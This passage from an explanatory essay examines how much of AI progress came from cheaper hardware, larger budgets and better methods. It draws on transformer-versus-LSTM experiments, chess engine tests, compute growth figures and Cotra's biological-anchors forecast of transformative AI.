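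Multiplying the gains from separate changes exaggerates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern transformer together to imitate one from 2017. The modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the imitation, although the four separate gains multiply to 3.55. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. Based on the separate gains, the transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured only 7.9 times.

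They suggest that old parts work badly in a new design. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

### An advantage that grows with scale

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must store any information it may use later in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can access each earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered more at larger scales by training transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the remaining loss.

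An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives a ratio of about 77. With C training operations, the avoidable loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with C operations by using a number proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold.

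This result is relevant to the earlier dispute over whether the data alone determine the exponents. Both kinds of network were trained on the same text, so the difference must come from the method. By contrast, the 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later refinements helped by roughly the same factor at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3×10²² operations, their figure for the training budgets of 2023. They estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM baseline:

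| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' balance of size and text | 352 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' balance | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |

Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to divide the credit, which is the same as counting doublings. A 3,360-fold gain is 11.7 doublings, and 10.3 of them, or 88%, come from the two changes whose value grows with scale.

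Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates a trend over another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the same two changes still accounted for most of it.

Poor settings could also have made the LSTMs perform worse, because few researchers have looked for the best settings for large LSTMs. Researchers long thought that transformers needed the modern rule for adjusting parameters, until someone found settings that made an older rule almost as good. The finding that the transformers' advantage grows with scale is therefore more reliable than any particular total.

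Scale may matter even more than these figures suggest. The "other improvements" include a constant twofold gain, taken from earlier studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites newer estimates. One is a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and another is a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with computation.

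### Better text at a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues used only one collection of text, so their experiments could not measure the value of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the model design and the data. They took one published design and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on every combination. They measured the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss, because loss is hard to compare across different texts.

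With 10¹⁹ operations, replacing 2019 training text with 2025 training text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while replacing the model design gave 3.7. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newer text from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise text that improves models.

The two gains multiply to 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the experiments on components, measuring each improvement separately exaggerated their combined effect.

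Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text too. They also think that a compute-equivalent gain does not capture the main value of many improvements in model design. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or take impossibly long, and better designs have made it possible to use more computation. Such an improvement shows little or no gain on a small model that already trains well.

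### Old chess programs on new computers

Chess allows a simpler test, because old programs still run and the Elo rating gives a common measure of strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent in games between them.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for two experiments. One would measure how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on an old computer. The other would measure how much computing power an old program needs to match a new program running on a new computer. He expected the results to differ, because programmers design for the computers they have. The comparison on old hardware measures how much better the new program is at the old task, while the comparison on new hardware also includes how well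 it is adapted to faster machines.

A writer who goes by hippke had already tested new chess software on simulated old hardware in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). The program Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a desktop computer from 1994 and about 1/44,000 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The computing power needed to match a person at chess evidently depends on the program, which further weakens Moravec's use of chess to check his estimate of the brain's power.

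The test did not reduce the memory to what old machines had. It also showed a limit to what better software can do, because the modern program's advantage shrank on even slower computers, such as those of the 1980s. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines and needed about twice as much computing power to reach a rating of 3000.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) reports the opposite test, in which Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, played Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 Elo points behind.

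| Program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 1994 Pentium | 2415 |
| Rebel 6 | Modern server | 2689 |
| Stockfish 8 | 1994 desktop (simulated) | 2850 |
| Stockfish 13 | Modern server | 3630 |

With about 200 times the computing power, the chess engine Rebel gained 274 of the 1,215 rating points that separated it from Stockfish 13. On this basis, hippke credited hardware with 23% of the progress and software with 77%. The ratings come from different lists and time limits, so small differences mean little.

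But hardware's share of the gain depends on which program gets the faster computer. On a modern machine, Rebel could examine 17.5 million positions per move instead of 90,000, and it gained about 36 points per doubling. Stockfish 13 matched the faster Rebel when examining only about 20,000 positions per move. Increasing that to 17.5 million raised its rating by about 940 points, or 96 per doubling. If each doubling added the same number of points, Stockfish would have been rated about 2900 at Rebel's original 90,000 positions, and faster hardware would account for about 730 of the total 1,215 points gained, or 60%. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the first doublings usually help most. Even so, the same improvement in hardware helped Stockfish much more than it helped Rebel.

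The two directions give more similar results over shorter periods. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. In the reverse test, which had only ten games, Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with roughly a thirtieth of the power. Affordable computers became about eight times as fast over those eight years, which was enough to close half of the rating gap between the two versions on one list and 30% on another.

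Chess may not be typical of AI. One commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that a field has such a long and steady record only if no single breakthrough solved its problem. An old machine may also be fast enough to run a method but too slow for anyone to have developed the method on it. Another commenter pointed to the board game Go, in which a trained neural network can play well on one ordinary processor core, but training it on a computer from twenty years ago would have been hopeless.

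### What "alone" can mean

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted can show what each kind of progress would achieve alone. The table gives the avoidable loss, and its column for 10²² operations relies on their long extrapolation.

| Method | 10¹⁶ operations | 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Transformer | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Using a million times the computation reduces the LSTM's avoidable loss 2.5-fold. Switching to a transformer with no extra computation reduces it 1.2-fold. According to the curves, making both changes reduces it 4.3-fold, more than the threefold reduction expected if the two effects only multiplied. The gains from better methods and more computation multiply, and some methods also increase the gain from each further doubling of computation.

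As with chess, the size of the transformer's advantage depends on the direction of the comparison. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10²² operations using about 1/340 as many. But an LSTM would need roughly 3,000 times as many operations to match a transformer trained with 10²². If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a fixed budget would buy that increase after about 23 years.

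How much a faster computer helps depends on the method it runs. *Hardware alone* is right that an existing method can keep improving as computers get faster, but someone still had to invent the method, and a poor one needs much more computation for each improvement. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times the computation with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a transformer.

The gain from better methods also depends on the size of the training budget. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculated that methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in budgets, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade or so of better methods raised efficiency perhaps 20-fold, less than the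 32-fold increase in computing power that Moore's law gives in ten years.

Apparently steady progress in methods can even come from a single old idea that becomes more valuable as models get larger. A series of ever larger transformers of one unchanged design appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but nothing after the first year when measured against a simpler transformer.

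Forethought argues that bigger computers also make good methods easier to find. If an improvement yields a 6-fold gain in a small experiment and a 100-fold gain in a large one, researchers with large computers will notice it even if they implement it badly, while those with small ones may dismiss it or never see an advantage. This argument provides a mechanism for the view that *hardware sets the date*, which the history of forecasts could not. The chess results are evidence against that view, because desktop computers were fast enough to play at Kasparov's level in 1994, about two decades before anyone wrote Stockfish 8. Even in chess, faster machines may have helped programmers find the method, since Christiano notes that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from playing enormous numbers of games.

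## What drove past progress in AI

Experiments on old and new programs show what a faster computer or a better method can do. To find out how much computers and methods actually improved, researchers need records of what past systems achieved, how much computation they used and what that computation cost.

### Chess, Go and the weather

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiled records of progress in game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation, logic problems and machine learning. Gains from better methods were typically 50% to 100% as large as gains from faster hardware, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Roughly half of the improvement in each game came from hardware,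 though the chess estimates were noisy.

In other fields, the rate at which methods improved varied widely. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, became about twice as fast every year on the same hardware. Programs for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions, improved by only 5% to 15% a year in competitions. Moore's law, at 41% a year, falls between these rates. Grace warned that people tend to write about fields where methods have improved quickly, so published examples probably exaggerate what methods contribute.

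Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with the logarithm of computing power in five fields:

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error smaller by about 0.3 °F | 73–94% |
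| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In all five, a tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same improvement each time, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power. A weather forecasting program, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks takes about eight times the computation. The US weather agency's computing power grew by 48% a year, and the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Weather forecasting is the closest example in the record to progress from hardware alone. Physicists already knew the main equations and mostly lacked the speed to solve them in detail, whereas nobody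 has equations of that kind for intelligence.

The last column of the table probably overstates the role of hardware. Computers and methods improved over the same decades, and if better programs arrive in step with faster computers, a comparison like this counts the gains from both as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this for weather forecasting, where they credit both computing power and the algorithms that use it. They have good reasons to think that computing power causes improvement. Forecasters test a method by running it for longer than a real forecast would allow, and organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on forecasting computers. This shows that more computing helps, but not how much of the past gain it produced. The evidence on proteins is especially thin. Of about 200 papers, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing power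 used, and two of those described DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which also had new designs.

Hardware's estimated share of progress in chess depends on which program is used to measure the effect of faster computers. Over six decades, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year and used 38% more computing power each year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. At 242 points per tenfold increase, hardware accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points, or 90%. But the figure of 242 comes from comparing programs of different periods, and the later ones were also better written. When hippke moved one unchanged program, Rebel 6, to a faster computer, it gained only 36 points per doubling of computing power, or 120 per tenfold increase. At that rate, hardware accounts for 17 points a year, or 45%, close to Grace's estimate of half. The Deep Blue team expected 200 points per tenfold increase,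 which implies 74%. At the 96 points per doubling that Stockfish 13 gained, hardware would account for more than the entire improvement.

In Go, computing power explains only half of the variation in programs' strength, and programs typically scored about 400 points above or below what their computing power predicted. One reason is a change of method in 2006. Earlier programs judged a position largely by rules that people wrote. Monte Carlo tree search plays many partly random games from a position to the end and favours the moves that win most often. It soon brought programs to the level of a strong amateur on a small board. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, although the astrophysicist Piet Hut had said in 1997 that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best people at Go. By a rough count, AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as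 much computing power as Deep Blue. Better processors contributed a factor of about 100, and using more of them contributed a factor of 75.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this ultimately to Moore's law, or more broadly to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. Available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers can improve their results only by building in what they know about the task. This helps at first, but once computers become much faster, the built-in knowledge makes it harder to use simpler methods that could take advantage of the extra speed.

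Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs that imitated human understanding, and Go, where search and learning from self-play did the same twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that needed much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods for discovering knowledge, above all search and learning.

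The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later in *A Better Lesson*. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), which responds to both men, Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded only because people found the designs that made them work. If he is right, none of Sutton's examples relied on search and learning alone.

The historical record supports both Sutton's view of which methods win and Brooks's point that faster computers did not supply those methods. The strongest programs in chess and Go used search on a huge scale, and among language models the transformer replaced the LSTM, whose disadvantage grows with the amount of computation. But computers had been getting faster for decades before anyone applied Monte Carlo tree search to Go. Later work on chess also reduced the need for computing power, as hippke's test of Stockfish 8 on simulated old hardware showed.

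Sutton's essay contains much of Brooks's point. He writes that speech recognition advanced when computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". He also grants that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which somebody had to design. His lesson is therefore advice about which methods to invent, given that computation will keep getting cheaper, rather than a version of *hardware alone*.

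### Cheaper chips and larger budgets since 2012

Sutton's explanation fits the chess programs well, since their computing power grew at almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. It fits the period since 2012 less well. In that year AlexNet trained for under a week on two gaming cards. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put the recent growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys has grown 1.5-fold a year and investment in hardware 2.5-fold. A lower rate for hardware, about 1.3-fold, appears in work by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Over the 14 years to 2026, these rates compound as follows:

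| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over 14 years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, lower estimate | 1.3× | 39× | 5.3 |
| Price-performance, higher estimate | 1.5× | 290× | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 4× | 270 million× | 28 |

Cheaper computation therefore supplied 5 to 8 of the 28 doublings, or 19% to 29%. The other 20 to 23 came from spending about 900,000 to 7 million times as much, on more chips and longer runs. A training run that cost $100 in 2012 would correspond to one that cost between $90 million and $700 million in 2026. Moore's law in the strict sense accounts for only part of the 19% to 29%, because some of the improvement in AI chips came from using numbers with fewer bits.

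If budgets had stayed at their 2012 level, the largest training run of 2026 would have used only 39 to 290 times as much computation as the largest of 2012. The largest actual training runs grew fourfold a year and passed that level within about three to four years, before anyone had introduced the transformer. A field with fixed budgets might still have invented the transformer, but could have trained it only at a scale where many of its advantages are small.

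Cheaper chips were important despite their small share, because the factors multiply and removing any one of them makes the rest much less useful. At 2012 prices, a training run that costs $500 million today would have cost between $20 billion and $146 billion, which probably no company would have paid. Falling prices made the largest runs affordable, but those runs also required investors willing to increase budgets about a millionfold. Investors and companies kept paying for larger models because each one worked better than the last.

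### How fast methods have improved

Researchers usually measure progress in AI methods by tracking how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same period. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later analysed about a hundred image classifiers and found a faster rate, with better methods halving the computation needed every nine months.

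Estimates for language models differ more. Tadepalli collects several, and two others come from separate papers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers the cost of running finished models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale of ability. In the table, a factor of 3 means that the same result takes a third as much computation a year later.

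| What the estimate covers | Source | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | OpenAI | 1.7 | not given |
| Image classifiers | Epoch AI | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Training of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Tadepalli, from an earlier study | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Only those improvements that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | Tadepalli, from the LSTM and transformer experiments | 1.1 | not given |
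| Running openly available models, 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |
| Training, measured on the combined scale | Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 |

The lowest and highest estimates differ partly because the figure of 1.1 leaves out the transformer and the better balance between model size and amount of training text, since the value of both depends on the size of the computer. Counting them as progress in methods gives a rate of two or more, but if they were valuable mainly because budgets grew, part of the credit belongs to spending.

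The figure of 6 depends on how much ability extra computation buys. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's ability C is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is its training compute, k is the value of computation and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from families of Llama models, in which Meta had trained several sizes by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C constant, this reduces the necessary compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k was 0.20 for one Llama family and 0.12 for another, and these values lead to yearly factors of 4 and 20. If computation is worth less, the same rise in ability requires more progress in methods to explain it. Nobody can determine the rate of progress in methods precisely without first knowing the value of computation, and Ho and colleagues had to estimate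 it from twelve models by one company.

Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth rates for chips, spending and methods to get the growth in what they call effective compute, the amount of computation that would have the same effect if methods had not improved. The table shows each factor's share of the yearly growth in effective compute, using their rates for chips and spending and three different rates for methods. The shares are again based on the number of doublings.

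| Assumed progress in methods | Cheaper chips | Greater spending | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× a year | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| 3× a year | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| 6× a year | 13% | 29% | 58% |

The dispute over methods greatly affects the last two columns but has much less effect on the first. The share from chips is under a third in every row, and would be even smaller at the lower hardware rate of 1.3-fold a year.

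### What separated 809 language models

The growth rates show how much each ingredient increased, but not how much it improved performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and attributed the differences to four sources: training compute, progress shared across the field (inferred from release dates), lasting advantages of particular developers, and anything peculiar to a single model.

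Because a score can't exceed 100%, the analysis used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. Ten times the training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only about a third of the variation. Nearly half was specific to individual models, and efficiency varied widely even among models from the same company.

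Compute mattered much more among the best models. The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. That is a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater training compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while factors specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from training compute, which rose about 5,000-fold between the two models. Over the same period, shared progress in methods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

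The 5,000-fold increase is probably too large. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, about 4×10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. If GPT-4.5 used as much as Grok 4, the increase was about 600-fold and contributed 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. Starting from GPT-4 instead of Llama 2 would also make the increase smaller, because GPT-4 was much larger and came out several months earlier. When they left out every estimate from the website, training compute remained the main source of improvement at the frontier, but its exact share is less certain than the range of 80% to 90% suggests.

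Training compute grew mainly because companies spent more, so their result is not evidence that hardware progress drives AI. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, it would have grown 1.9-fold in the roughly year and a half between the two models' releases. By the same formula, this would have raised the log-odds by 0.22 and Llama 2's score from 30% to about 35%.

Methods mattered most for matching a level of performance that other models had already reached. Among the major developers, the computation needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. The developers' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. These figures may overstate the contribution of methods, because a developer can train a small model on text generated by a larger one, and the small model's training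 compute then excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because their data did not capture the extra computation. When they added the ten for which they had scores, they found that progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute. Reasoning models have since become the leading models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from later stages of training like this one and from letting models use more computation when they answer.

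The change coincided with faster progress. On a scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by about 0.55 units, Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The evidence for a sudden acceleration is moderate, because their method also gave a false positive in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration.

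Gundlach and colleagues examined how much recent progress came from spending more on each answer, using test scores and the prices of running models between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models with the best score for their price improved only about half as fast with price held constant as when it could rise. The effect was much smaller for competition mathematics and fixing software bugs, where progress was 12% to 14% faster when spending could rise. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved those two skills without making each answer more expensive.

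The price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For openly available models, where competition leaves little room for profit, it fell 4.6-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.4 to cheaper hardware and 3.2 to better methods. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for just under a quarter of this decline, close to hardware's share of the growth in training compute. But the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Users of the leading systems, like the companies that train them, are therefore getting more intelligence partly by paying for more computation.

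Neither study counts the computation used in reinforcement learning, so the division between computing power and method is less certain for the models of 2025 and 2026 than for earlier ones. Reasoning is a good example of the kind of method Sutton recommended. It is hard to assign to either category because people had to find it, but its main effect is to let a model turn more computation into better answers.

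### What the systems of late 2026 can do

By late 2026, chips, spending and methods together had produced systems that outperform most specialists on some very hard problems. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time when a force acts on the fluid. Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve the standard form of the satisfiability problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical papers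 that a system produced in one batch. AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would let a user take over a computer, and drafted repairs for them.

As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They also reported that leading systems had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. A single success on a huge task does not show reliability, so the two descriptions are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows how quickly a list of weaknesses can go out of date.

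METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress more systematically. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. He uses an estimate that 46% of this growth came from better methods, with a range of 31% to 71%, and the rest from training compute. This split assumes that the horizon grows in step with effective compute, so it is not a direct measurement. On the same assumption, cheaper chips alone would have doubled the horizon only every two and a half to four years.

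Human-level intelligence is a broader standard than these results meet. Most of the achievements involve answers that a computer can check, such as a formal proof or a program that passes its tests. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. They average 3.2 on METR's 16-point scale of messiness, and none exceeds 8. Good results on such tasks are weaker evidence about work in which the goal is vague, other people are involved, and nobody can tell for months whether the result was right.

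The largest achievements also took a great deal of computation. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of repeating them to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If chips alone improved, at 1.5-fold a year, the same job would still cost nearly $90 million.

Genewein and colleagues, writing after these results, still treat human-level AI as a goal that may be reached "within the next decade or less". AI companies' hiring suggests that people are still needed even in a field where AI is strong. By the estimates Tadepalli uses, the leading laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year since late 2022. In October 2026 he still modelled AI research as divided between tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, although he noted that some experts expect almost complete automation within a few years.

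## What experts and forecasters have concluded

Moravec's forecasts left out the computation needed for training. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based her forecast on that computation. When she announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its numbers might still change, but it soon became a standard reference in arguments about when advanced AI would arrive.

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a single "transformative" AI model, rather than asking directly about human-level intelligence. She defined transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By her definition, it would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20–30% a year instead of 2–3%.

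### From a brain to a date

Cotra first estimated how many operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used the brain as a guide because it is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. The computation that went into it can be counted in several ways, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes six, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts those of all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a roundworm.

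Three more anchors imagine a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain and has as many parameters as networks of that speed usually have. Training it takes

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Scaling laws give the number of examples. Cotra called the seconds per example the horizon, meaning how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to its parameters helped. This takes about a second for predicting the next word, but might take months for some skills. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and named the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor uses the longest horizons but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

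| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra put the lifetime median about 10,000 times above the 10²⁴ operations of a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that a much lower median would have implied that some AI systems of the time already had a good chance of being transformative, which they clearly were not.

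She then estimated when someone could pay for the training. She assumed that better methods would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The probability for a given year is the share of her estimates of the necessary computation that a developer could afford by then. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

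### The input that went wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the model's forecasts with what happened. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version by Tom Davidson. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Both versions were close on spending and the price of computation. But Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the gap compounds to more than 200-fold.

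Underestimated progress in methods accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The model assumed that methods would improve 1.3-fold a year, while the estimate Crox used was 3.0-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on OpenAI's study of AlexNet, in which the computation needed for the same performance halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace because she thought a broad ability would improve more slowly than a score on one narrow test. She admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander suggests that AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. However, estimates of progress in methods vary widely, and some of the gains exist only because budgets grew, so part of the error may concern spending instead.

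A rough calculation shows how much each trend matters. The medium-horizon anchor requires 60 million times the estimated 5×10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Better methods since 2020 had already closed part of that gap, fourfold at Cotra's rate or about 240-fold at the rate Crox used. The remaining wait depends on what keeps improving:

| What improves after 2025 | Growth per year | Years to reach the anchor |
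|---|---|---|
| Chips, budgets and methods, at Cotra's rates | 2.5× | 18 |
| Chips, budgets and methods, at the rates Crox used | 10.7× | 5 |
| Chips only, at Epoch AI's recent rate | 1.49× | 31 |

The second row matches Crox's result of 2030, which he got by putting the corrected rates into Davidson's model. The third row includes all the spending and research up to 2025 and then relies on cheaper chips alone, which still take until the mid-2050s to reach human-level intelligence. With the methods of 2020 and a fixed budget, cheaper chips would never reach it under Cotra's assumptions, because the price of computation would have to fall 60-millionfold and she allowed only a millionfold fall. All of these dates depend on the anchor, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

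The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption turned out not to be the weak point, but he also noticed how little research supported the model's figure for methods. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra used single fixed values for the trends in price and methods, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

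In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she now required a less capable model. She had pictured one that could do nearly all the work of a scientist, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. A model might also learn that kind of work with short horizons, which would reduce the compute needed for training.

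### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against forecasting AI from estimates of the brain's computing power, in an imaginary dialogue that opens with Moravec's forecast of a brain-equivalent supercomputer by about 2010. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected strong AI at about the same time, but only the supercomputer was built.

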